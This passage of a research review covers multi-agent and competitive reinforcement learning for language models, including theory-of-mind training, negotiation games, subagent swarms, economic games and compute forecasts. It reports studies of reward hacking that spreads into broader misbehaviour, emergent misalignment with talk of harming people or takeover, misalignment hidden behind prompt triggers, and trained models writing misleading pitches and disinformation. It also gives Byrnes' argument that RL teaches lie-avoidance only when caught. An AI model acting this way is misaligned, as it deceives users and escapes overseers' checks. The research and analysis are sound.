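| Guess about the opponent | Bargaining, first player | Bargaining, second player | Poker, first player | Poker, second player |
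|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.009 | 0.406 | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| The model's own | 0.160 | 0.429 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| The truth | 0.197 | 0.506 | 0.232 | 0.195 |

The model did better with its own guesses than with random ones in every column, so it was using them, though they made little difference for the second player in bargaining.

The opponents in these tests used different reasoning methods, but all ran on the same base model. This setting is favourable because the model judges its guesses by its own predictions of what a player would do, and the opponents were closely related to it. Against people, the quality of the reward would depend on how well a 3-billion-parameter model predicts human replies, an ability it learned mostly from human text.

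*ToM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict its partner, without any reward for the task. Two copies of Qwen3-8B work together, each with a private view. The method samples ten of one copy's internal states as it reasons, and trains the other copy to produce similar states from what it can see. After training, the model generates ten such states before it reasons about its next move.

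In Overcooked, the cooking game Carroll and colleagues used, this raised the average score from 94.7 to 106.7. A model that could read its partner's actual plans scored 117.7, so the predictions provided about half the gain that access to the plans did. Training the model to write its predictions in words raised the score only to 97.6. The benefit also held with GPT-5.4, an unfamiliar and much stronger partner, where the gain over the original model was 17.3 points.

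The same approach raised the rate of successful deals in a six-party negotiation from 62% to 71%. In Decrypto, a game about secret codes, it helped the model understand its teammate's clues and intercept the other team's. Predicting a partner can therefore improve competitive play without any competitive reward. Such prediction is a kind of imitation, though the model imitates a copy of itself rather than a person.

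Hua and colleagues found something similar in negotiation. They trained a model on examples in which the negotiator first infers the other side's preferences, then acts, and then predicts the reply. This worked better than training on the actions alone. How well the negotiation went was related to the prediction of the reply, but not to the inference about preferences.

A simpler idea is to apply RL to theory-of-mind questions, rewarding each right answer. Sneheel Sarangi and Hanan Salam tried this with small models in 2025. The models improved on the kinds of question they had trained on but not reliably on unfamiliar ones, and Sarangi and Salam concluded that the models had learned statistical patterns in the tests. A set of stories about moved objects has a limited number of plots, so a model can answer correctly without tracking beliefs, as it can in pretraining. Such shortcuts are less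 dependable against opponents that are also learning, because those opponents can change their behaviour once a shortcut starts to work.

Zhang and colleagues measured much of the improvement in social reading on the same kind of game they used for training, so some of it could also be specific to Avalon or Werewolf.

### Training models to work together

Models that are good at a task don't automatically cooperate well. *Collaborative Reasoner* asks two agents to discuss a problem, challenge wrong answers and agree on a solution. Existing models sometimes failed together on problems they could solve alone, which the paper attributes to poor social behaviour. To improve this, the project used conversations between copies of a model as training data. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play RL to both cooperation and competition. Its games include noughts and crosses, Kuhn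 poker and a small version of Hanabi, according to Jiang and colleagues.

The clearest example from a large developer is also cooperative. In January 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 with what it calls an agent swarm. An orchestrator agent divides a task among as many as 100 subagents, which work at the same time. Moonshot trained the orchestrator by RL but kept the subagents frozen, so training doesn't change how they write their reports. The orchestrator receives these reports as observations, much like web search results.

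Freezing the subagents avoids a credit assignment problem. If the final answer is wrong, the orchestrator may have divided the task badly, or one subagent may have made a mistake, and a single reward can't distinguish these cases. Moonshot rewarded the orchestrator mainly for the quality of the final result. It also added temporary bonuses for running subagents in parallel and for subtasks the subagents completed, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything itself.

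Training a model to orchestrate subagents can teach it to delegate clearly and to judge how much another agent can handle. But a subagent has no interests of its own and no reason to mislead the orchestrator, and it never adapts. It is therefore much easier to work with than a person, and the training does little to develop the model's theory of mind.

No large developer appears to have disclosed training its main model in contests with other agents. Microsoft researchers worked on *One Model, All Roles* and SocialRL, and Alibaba researchers worked on the hidden-role games, but these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters.

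| Work | Starting model | Reward | Other agents during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV, 1.5B | competitive between teams, shared within them | learning players and one frozen crewmate |
| Zhang and colleagues, full games | small open models | competitive, through reading and influence | learning teammates, pretrained opponents |
| Jiang and colleagues, conversation | Qwen2.5-7B | mixed, from a judge | a learning copy |
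| Jiang and colleagues, Werewolf | Qwen3-4B | competitive between teams | learning copies |
| Hua and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | competitive over prices, mixed in other tasks | a counterpart, which can be an outside model |
| *EpiAgent* | Qwen2.5-3B | mixed or competitive, plus prediction | a learning copy |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | none, only prediction | a copy |
| Moonshot's agent swarm | Kimi K2.5 | cooperative | frozen subagents |

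### What the starting models could already do

Every model in the table had learned language from human text before it was trained with other agents, and several already had much of the skill the experiments measured. In dividing camping supplies, SocialRL's untrained model scored 0.476 and the specialist only 0.503. The score on the marketplace task rose much more, from 0.174 to 0.838, but that model had already been trained on supervised examples of bargaining before RL began.

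Without any training, Zhang and colleagues prompted models playing villagers in Werewolf to write down who they thought the wolves were and how they wanted to influence the other players. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 24% to 37% and Qwen3-4B's from 21% to 34%. When Qwen3-4B only planned how to influence others, its win rate fell to 12%. A villager who persuades people without first working out whom to suspect can easily get the wrong player ejected. Both models could already do some of the necessary reasoning, as GPT-4.1 could in the inspection game, but didn't do it unprompted.

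Some of the gains came from making fewer illegal moves, which isn't a social skill. In *EpiAgent*'s version of poker, an illegal move ended the game with a heavy penalty, and the ordinary prompted model made one in 23% of games. RL cut this to less than 0.1%, even without training in guessing the opponent's persona. In games where neither side broke a rule, *EpiAgent* averaged 0.042, compared with −0.026 for the model with ordinary RL. This difference is smaller than the one across all games, but it is better evidence of skill at reading an opponent.

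The starting model also limits what training can achieve. Jiang and colleagues found that small models often lost track of long conversations or repeated what other players had said, which made more advanced social behaviour hard to study. A frontier model would have fewer of these problems, but it would already have learned more social skill from text, so the same training might add less.

Lewis et al. and He et al. tested their bots on people. The newer experiments use much better language models and more varied opponents, but their main results still come from games against software.

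## 2025 to 2026: how reinforcement and competition change social conduct

A seller who can tell how much a buyer would pay might use that to find a price that suits them both, or to charge the most the buyer would accept. The experiments with social deduction and negotiation mostly measured this kind of skill and provided little evidence of how models use it. Training could change a model's conduct even without an opponent, because models trained by RL on maths and code have behaved more selfishly than ordinary models in some economic games. Rewarding a model for beating its rivals could change its conduct more directly, if lying helps it win.

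### Reasoning models in economic games

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared ordinary and reasoning models from four companies. In their public goods game, each of four players starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a pot, which is doubled and divided equally among all four. If everybody contributes, everybody ends up with 200. But a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, so that player would always end up with more by keeping them. The prisoner's dilemma poses the same problem for two players. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of 100 points to give to a partner.

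Each model played each game 100 times:

| Model | Share given, dictator game | Cooperated, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated, public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95 | 96 |
| o1 | 42% | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 32% | 96 | 93 |

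The reasoning version gave less in every comparison, but the size of the difference varied greatly. GPT-4o and o1 differ in much more than RL, since OpenAI released them seven months apart. Claude is a cleaner comparison because the same model answered with reasoning on and off, and its cooperation fell by only 4 and 6 points with reasoning on. DeepSeek-V3 already cooperated rarely in the prisoner's dilemma, so R1 had little room to cooperate less.

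Another of Li and Shirado's experiments suggests that RL may not have changed the models' inclinations. When they had GPT-4o work through the public goods game in 15 steps before deciding, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%, although its weights had not changed. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. Writing out the reasoning was therefore enough to make the model less generous, and RL could matter mainly because it teaches models to write out their reasoning every time.

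The instructions also didn't tell the models whose interests to serve. One of GPT-4o's five-step plans ended with an unprompted reminder to "ensure self-interest". If a model treats the game as an economics exercise, the textbook answer is to keep the points, and RL on problems with one correct answer may strengthen the habit of looking for one. Li and Shirado suggest instead that reasoning techniques retain a zero-sum bias from their origins in programs that beat people at poker. This seems unlikely for DeepSeek-R1, whose RL on reasoning involved no opponent.

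They also tested whether models would give up points to punish someone who had taken points from a third player. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. Gemini's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart, but DeepSeek's and Claude's punished more, so the results are less consistent for punishment than for generosity.

In a repeated version, groups of four played ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by relying on GPT-4o's contributions, but GPT-4o then contributed less. o1 contributed more when it played with GPT-4o than with copies of itself, so it was adjusting to its partners rather than following a fixed rule.

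### Contributions, fines and a mistake

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a longer public goods game that allows rewards and fines. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds and get 20 tokens in each. If they are all in the same group, player $i$, who contributes $c_i$, earns

$$\pi_i = (20 - c_i) + \frac{1.6}{7}\sum_{j=1}^{7} c_j$$

before any rewards or fines. Each token a player contributes therefore returns about 0.23 tokens to that player, and 1.6 tokens to the group. In every round, players choose between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't. Where sanctions are allowed, a player can spend a token to give another player one token or take away three.

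| Players | Average contribution | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | 18.3 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
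| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The reasoning models contributed less, but all of them came from OpenAI, and o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting each played only once. The o3-mini results also go against the paper's title, since contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, although payoffs fell. At the high setting, players finished with less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. This is likely because each fine costs the two players involved a total of four tokens, and this version used fines more heavily than any other model.

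Judging by the models' explanations, some of the ordinary models' cooperation may come from poor arithmetic. Llama, the most generous model, justified a full contribution as a way to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". But a player gets back less than a quarter of what it puts in, so contributing lowers its own payoff unless other players reward the contribution. A model that learned to calculate this correctly would stop cooperating without having become any less kind. o1-mini calculated correctly and explained that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff.

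### How misconduct spreads

Training can also change conduct far outside the task it rewards. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat for rewards on coding tasks also misbehaved more widely, and that presenting the cheating as acceptable during training reduced this wider misbehavior.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for results like this. It describes a similar finding from 2025, when Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple requests. The model then also expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, which researchers call emergent misalignment. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, a technique called inoculation prompting, the model learned to write the same code without becoming broadly malicious.

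Marks and colleagues think that a language model treats each training example as evidence about the character it is playing. Bayes' rule gives the idea a simple form:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

where $c$ is a possible character, $x$ the request and $y$ the reply that training reinforces. Suppose the model starts out 99% sure that the assistant is honest and 1% sure that it is malicious. An honest assistant writes insecure code by accident 1% of the time, and a malicious one does it 90% of the time. After one example of insecure code, the probability of malice rises from 1% to 48%, and after two it is 99%. But if the user asked for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the examples leave the probability at 1%.

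So for a seller trained by RL, the setting of a lie could matter as much as the reward for it. Lying is part of Werewolf, so learning to lie there needn't lead a model to adopt a dishonest character. But a model that earns money by hiding a cracked bicycle frame is deceiving a buyer who expects honesty, and it might become dishonest in other tasks too, even if dishonesty was never rewarded in them.

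Inoculation may not be a complete remedy. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context, and it cites a critique of the inoculation results. If a model has learned to misbehave only after a certain kind of prompt, tests without that kind of prompt won't reveal the problem. The model could still misbehave with a customer whose message resembles the training prompt.

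### Competing for customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested competitive rewards more directly. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches for electronics, statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, the model wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, read both and chose one. The model then learned to imitate the pitch that most customers chose.

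A second method, which El and Zou call text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each customer had thought of the two pitches:

$$L = -\log \pi(m_{\text{win}} \mid a) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

Here $a$ is the product description, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the pitches, $m_{\text{win}}$ is the winning pitch, and $t_i$ is what customer $i$ wrote about them. The seller learns partly by predicting the audience, much as Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates learned by predicting who the imposter was.

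El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and had GPT-4o check the results for false or misleading claims. These are the figures for text feedback:

| Model and task | Win rate against the original | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
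| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in its source was at least 78. El and Zou also counted populist language, which rose from 26.7% to 29.9% of Qwen's campaign statements. However, classifying populism as misconduct is as much a political judgement as a technical one.

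The paper's abstract makes the results sound more alarming than the table does. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14.0% is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. The two figures also come from different training methods, and the method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deception by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. Only the social media figures come from the same model and training method. They are also the most worrying, because disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled.

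Deception also can't explain most of the extra sales. Even if every additional misleading pitch from Llama had turned a certain loss into a certain win, those pitches would account for only about 0.3 points of the 5.9-point rise in its win rate. Most of the improvement must have come from something that GPT-4o didn't flag, perhaps livelier writing or vague praise such as "high-quality materials". A company could therefore discard the flagged pitches and keep nearly all of the gain, so the trade-off between sales and honesty is weaker than the paper's title suggests. By the same calculation, disinformation could explain up to 3.1 points of the 7.5-point gain for Qwen's posts, so a company could have more reason to keep it.

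The checker's errors add uncertainty. El and Zou compared its judgments with human ones on 20 examples of each kind of misconduct, half of them flagged, and the two mostly agreed. But ten unflagged pitches are too few to detect a 2% error rate, which would be about as large as the misconduct rates the checker measured in sales. The errors would partly cancel when comparing two models, unless training had changed the style of the pitches in a way that affected the checker.

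A different simulated audience weakened some of the results. When El and Zou described the customers and voters by age, education and income instead of by life story, populism still rose by 19% on average and misrepresentation in sales by 18%. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The audience evidently affects what a model learns to say, even when the same model plays every listener.

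Real people preferred the pitches of Llama trained with text feedback to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the rate the simulation had predicted. But they only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. They didn't receive the product, so they couldn't discover that the case wasn't silicone and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge to penalise fabrication. They also point out that buyers may increasingly send AI agents to shop for them, which would make simulated customers a realistic audience.

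It is also debatable how much of this is due to competition. The rival pitches came from the same model, which learned what readers prefer. Models learn sycophancy from human feedback in much the same way, without a rival seller. Both of El and Zou's methods trained a model on its own winning pitches, so some of the change could come from training on its own writing. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would show how much.

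### Strangers giving directions

Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *CONSCIENTIA*, put models on both sides of an attempted deception. In a simplified New York City, 150 navigators try to reach their destinations while 100 manipulators try to persuade them to take routes past billboards. No agent can see which role another has. All the agents start as Qwen3-4B. After each of ten simulation rounds, Sinha and colleagues trained both sides on examples labelled as desirable or undesirable, with a penalty for moving far from a reference model.

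The share of navigators who reached their destinations rose from 46.0% to 57.3% (from 69 to 86 of 150). They were still easy to mislead. Even in the best round, 70.7% passed at least one billboard. They nearly always rejected a manipulator's advice at first, but 84.6% of those who did so ended up at a billboard later. That figure was 57% after a single approach by a manipulator and 95% after several.

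These figures probably overstate how persuasive the manipulators were. A navigator counts as manipulated if it passes a billboard at any time, for any reason. A lost navigator will pass more billboards and meet more manipulators, so repeated approaches could correlate with billboard visits even if the advice had no effect. Three language models rated each navigator's susceptibility from transcripts, but their ratings agreed only weakly.

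The manipulators in *CONSCIENTIA* deceived people because that was their assigned role, so despite the phrase "emergent deception" in the paper's subtitle, the experiment doesn't show that competition makes an honest model dishonest. As training went on, the navigators became more willing to follow good advice from other navigators while still refusing most bad advice immediately, so facing manipulators hadn't simply taught them to distrust everyone.

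### Characters learned from text

Further RL could change a model's conduct a little or a lot, depending on what its good behaviour consists of now. According to Marks and colleagues, a base model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and science-fiction AIs. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. If that is right, a developer can predict the effects of RL by asking what sort of person would do what RL rewards.

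The best evidence that training shapes a model's character is inoculation prompting. Training on the same insecure code has very different effects depending on whether someone asked for the code, which is hard to explain if training only strengthens particular outputs. Facts can shape the character too. Researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

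Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. Features that researchers find in a base model usually represent similar things after later training. Some features are active when people in ordinary text are being sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic, and strengthening these features makes the assistant behave the same way.

Friendly conversation is much weaker evidence that Claude's social conduct comes from imitating people. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* acknowledges that the company trains Claude to be warm. Claude's odd mistakes are more informative. For example, it once told Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. No developer would reward that claim, but a person delivering snacks might well make it.

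Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The network may only simulate the Assistant, much as a computer runs a program, or it may have goals of its own and play the Assistant when that is useful. They also ask whether models will remain as much like characters as the amount of RL grows. A reply to *The persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong discusses this question and cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which training for agency starts to matter a great deal once it uses more compute than pretraining.

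Behaviour unlike that of any person or character would count against the account. Repeating the insecure-code experiment on models with increasing amounts of RL would be a more precise test. If it stopped mattering whether the user had asked for insecure code, the models would no longer be learning from what an action implies about the character who takes it.

### Kindness as a by-product of imitation

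Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that current models are mostly decent because they imitate people, but he expects superintelligent AI to be ruthless. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, from February 2026, he argues that there are only two practical ways an AI could found and run a company for years or invent a new science. It could copy what skilled people would do, or it could search for actions that achieve its goals. He calls the second "consequentialism" and says it makes a system ruthless by default because the search selects whatever works.

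He gives the example of a rule against lying. A system that learns the rule from penalties learns to avoid being caught lying, because undetected lies carry no penalty. He says people are different because evolution gave us social instincts as well as the ability to plan, and that nobody yet knows how to give a machine the equivalent. As evidence, he cites the long record of RL agents that exploited loopholes in their rewards before language models existed.

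Byrnes then argues that a superintelligence (ASI) has to go far beyond human data, which imitation can't do. So either language models will never become superintelligent and some other kind of AI will, or developers will change them until they run mainly on consequentialism. He expects the first. In either case, the kindness that comes from imitation would not survive by default.

For present models, he cites Yue and colleagues' finding that RL mostly selects among things a base model can already do. This supports his claim that these models' abilities come from imitation, but it also makes the RL of 2025 and 2026 look less dangerous. If RL only selects among human-like ways of acting, it can select a nasty one, but it can't easily produce a mind with no human traits. He and Marks and colleagues nearly agree on this, but they differ in how much human likeness they expect to remain once RL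 does more than select.

A commenter on Byrnes' post suggests that RL might produce a planner with human-like goals, because it starts from a model built on human behaviour. Byrnes replies with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and have to develop new science without any more human data. He thinks the only way to choose which new ideas to keep would be to test whether they work, and that centuries of such selection would dilute the influence of pretraining. The commenter answers that people have invented things for millennia by pursuing goals, without losing their social instincts, so a good enough imitation of people might do so too.

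The box makes Byrnes' argument clearer but is very different from any actual training run. A developer doesn't have to leave a model alone for a thousand years, and can return to human text or feedback whenever the model's conduct gets worse. This would help only if the developer noticed the change, which would be hard if the model avoided being caught.

The behaviour of coding agents is mild evidence that AI systems will not quickly lose their kindness. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* says he sought Byrnes out after noticing that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become surprisingly capable while staying friendly. Byrnes writes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that optimists see the models' apparent wish for approval as a reason for hope, while pessimists regard it as fake or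 too brittle to last.

Byrnes doesn't expect today's language models to be ruthless, so their good behaviour is weak evidence against him. Stronger evidence would be a system that got most of its abilities from RL, had gone well beyond human examples, and still told the truth when lying would help it and nobody would find out. Ineffable Intelligence plans to train an agent without any imitation, which might eventually allow such a test. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is available now, but it is a weaker test because it started with everything Kimi K2.5 had learned from people.

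### Human deceit and honest trade

Neither imitation nor competition consistently makes a model's social conduct better or worse. Human text is full of people lying to each other, and a model has to learn how they do it to predict that text well. Marks and colleagues give an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, before any RL. In the opening of a story, Linda asks her friend David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model continues the story by having David write a lukewarm reference that ruins her chances.

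Fiction about AI is another source. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding stories about good AIs to the training data. Kindness learned by imitation lasts only if later training selects a kind character from the many the model can imitate.

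Competition can likewise reward honesty, if the buyer comes back. Suppose a bicycle shop can make an extra $30 by lying about a bike's brakes. An honest shop earns $10 a month from each regular customer, who returns the following month with probability $\delta = 0.9$. The future custom is worth

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \times \$10 = \$90$$

so if customers always discover the lie and then stay away, lying loses the shop $60. If $\delta$ is zero, lying gains it $30. RL on single sales trains a model in the second situation. El and Zou's pitches had no later consequences, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues relabelled the players every round, so a generous player couldn't build up a reputation. These experiments left out much of what makes people deal fairly with each other in competitive markets.

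*CONSCIENTIA*'s navigators learned to cooperate selectively even among strangers, and training with lasting identities might encourage this much more. *Niceness is unnatural* disputes some people's further hope that developing among other agents would make an AI truly kind. The bicycle shop example shows why reputation alone isn't enough. If customers notice only one lie in four, the expected loss of business falls to $22.50, and lying becomes profitable again. A person with a conscience might still mention the brakes, but a model that had learned honesty only from the reward would have no reason to. Their behaviour would look the same until the chance of being caught fell below one in three.

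## 2027 to 2030: how much social skill competition could supply

Whether a shop gains by lying about brakes matters to a model only if the model learns by selling. A forecast therefore needs an estimate of how much future training will consist of contests with other agents. That share is the product of three fractions:

$$\text{competitive share} = r \times m \times c$$

Here $r$ is RL's share of the total compute used for pretraining and RL in a released model. $m$ is the fraction of RL compute that goes to multi-agent training, in which the model acts among other agents, and $c$ is the fraction of multi-agent training in which those agents compete. With the illustrative values $r = 0.5$, $m = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, the competitive share is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5%.

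$m$ is the least known of them, and no developer appears to have published it. Moonshot's agent swarm shows that $m$ was above zero for Kimi K2.5, but it could have been 1% or 40%, a fortyfold difference in the competitive share. Published figures that bear on $r$ run from roughly a tenth for DeepSeek-V3.2 to at most 85% for Composer 2.5. If the strongest models fall in that range, a guess of 30% is off by at most a factor of about three. $c$ can be zero, as it was for Moonshot's swarm, whose agents all worked towards the same result.

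The uncertainty about $c$ is partly about what counts as competition. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that self-play "did find a home" in methods such as debate and in giving a judge model an incentive to find mistakes in another model's work. He believed that developers were using these methods. If they count as contests, $c$ may already be substantial. But training a judge to find errors in algebra teaches it nothing about what people want, so even an exact measure of the competitive share would overstate how much training exercised social skill.

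### Why a small share could matter

The calculation says how much compute contests would use, which is different from how much they would change the model. When RL includes a KL penalty, the policy that maximises the objective is

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for reply $y$. This has the same form as the rule Cicero used to weigh human habit against gain. Suppose a seller invents a rival buyer in 2% of chats before RL, and the bluff adds 0.4 to its reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the fully trained seller bluffs in 53% of chats. Compute doesn't appear in the formula. The developer only needs enough of it for training to get close to $\pi^*$, which may not be much if the model already bluffs now and then.

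If the seller had bluffed in only one in a million chats, the same reward would raise the rate to about one in 18,000. So a little RL can make a large base model do more of something it already does, but it is much worse at producing behaviour the model almost never tries. Training without a KL penalty, as in SPIRAL, has no such fixed end point.

InstructGPT changed a great deal with an RL share below the 2.5% in the example. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* similarly reports that o1 far outscored GPT-4o on maths and science tests without much more training compute. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, so post-training alone drove 18 months of gains. This is weaker evidence about the effect of small RL shares, because OpenAI was increasing its RL compute severalfold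 in those months.

Sutskever also thinks that companies' base models are nearly alike because they learn from the same data, and that differences start to appear in RL. If he is right, someone comparing two companies' models will mostly notice the effects of RL and miss what both models learned from text, such as what an apology is for.

The order of training stages also matters. Contests near the end of training directly shape the finished model, but a later stage can undo their effects. If a developer teaches a model to haggle and then rewards it for pleasing raters, the model may lose some of its firmness.

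### Forecasts of the RL share

The most specific forecast dates from May 2025. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* predicted that if compute for RL on reasoning kept growing tenfold every few months, it would match the largest training runs "perhaps within a year", then slow to their overall growth rate of about fourfold a year. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, reasoning training then used between $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, the largest runs used over $10^{26}$, and each tenfold increase took three to five months. Closing that gap would take two or three such increases, or six to fifteen months, which fits the forecast.

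It is hard to say whether this came true. Judging by xAI's chart for Grok 4 two months later, it happened ahead of schedule, but DeepSeek's RL share was still far lower in December.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (June 2025), Dylan Patel and AJ Kourabi of SemiAnalysis wrote that spending on RL was generally small compared with pretraining and asked what prevented it from matching and exceeding pretraining, but they gave no date for when it might. A small prediction market on Manifold, *End of pre-training era for language models*, showed a 37% chance that a frontier model would use more compute for fine-tuning than for pretraining before 2026, counting RL as fine-tuning. In February 2026 Cursor announced Composer 1.5, a model that did use more compute for fine-tuning than for pretraining, though it is doubtful that Composer counts as a frontier model in the market's sense.

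A commenter on Ord's essay about RL scaling expects each kind of training to get at least 10% to 30% of compute for as long as both can use more, because each teaches things that the other can't and that will always matter for some part of the product. The commenter adds that a calculation might put the best RL share at 5% for abilities that either method can teach, while developers in practice spend 70% because many skills come only from RL. The exact floor looks like a guess, but the reasoning is sound. It also explains why a formula fitted to a single skill, like the chess law, could badly underestimate $r$ for a general assistant.

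How $r$ moves from here depends on which stage grows faster. If RL compute grows by a factor $g_{\text{RL}}$ each year and pretraining compute by $g_{\text{pre}}$, then after $t$ years

$$\frac{r_t}{1-r_t} = \frac{r_0}{1-r_0}\left(\frac{g_{\text{RL}}}{g_{\text{pre}}}\right)^{t}$$

Starting from 50% in 2027, $r$ would reach 89% in 2030 if RL grew fourfold a year and pretraining twofold. It would stay at 50% if both grew fourfold. If RL grew twofold and pretraining fourfold, it would fall to 11%. SemiAnalysis said developers were intensely focused on scaling RL, but also that OpenAI had fixed its problems with pretraining. The RL share for a general model in 2030 could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to four-fifths.

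### Predictions of more agents, without numbers

No numerical forecast of $m$ or $c$ appears to exist. The closest substitute is a pair of comments by Noam Brown, a leading researcher on Cicero who now works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, from June 2025, he said his team was interested in both collaboration and competition. He compared present AI systems to cavemen, who had roughly our brains but lacked the knowledge that billions of people later built up by cooperating and competing. A year later, in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, he said multi-agent work was "just scratching the surface" and needed frontier models to reach its potential.

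His slides for a Stanford course, *RL for LLMs* (2026), give a more practical reason. A model that reasons step by step must finish one step before starting the next, so long problems eventually take too long, whereas several agents can work at once. The slides predict "billions of persistent agents" that specialise and share knowledge. This is a forecast about how people will use models, and developers could run billions of agents without training them together.

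Brown also no longer thinks that an AI system needs a separate, explicit model of other agents to have theory of mind. By 2025 he thought that models develop an understanding of other agents implicitly as they get larger and more capable. If he is right, $m$ could rise because teams of agents are useful, while social skill still came mostly from elsewhere. *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (2025) argues instead for building the ability to deal with other agents directly into foundation models.

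John Schulman, who led the RLHF work behind ChatGPT and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, likes contests for another reason, that they provide an automatic curriculum. TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a page of quotations, quotes him as being "pretty fond of ideas around multi-agent training and games". He didn't say how much compute he would use for them.

### A company of copies

A large experiment from November 2026 shows how far $m$ can rise while $c$ stays at zero. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) at the company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, all running on the same weights. They share files and a message board, and a deadline rewards them for working in parallel. Moonshot froze its subagents, but Zarov and colleagues trained every agent. They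 gave every token from every agent the same advantage, computed from the organisation's total reward, and didn't try to divide the credit.

The trained organisation scored 39.0% on a set of olympiad proofs, compared with 23.8% for the same model working alone. But over 12 benchmarks, a single agent that wrote as many tokens achieved about four-fifths of the organisation's gain. The researchers estimate that the single agent took about three times as long, so most of what a developer gets from the organisation is speed, as one would expect from Brown's slides. The title of *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) makes the same objection more strongly. Organisations also didn't help on coding benchmarks, where developers have done much of their RL. These results are reasons to expect $m$ to grow slowly.

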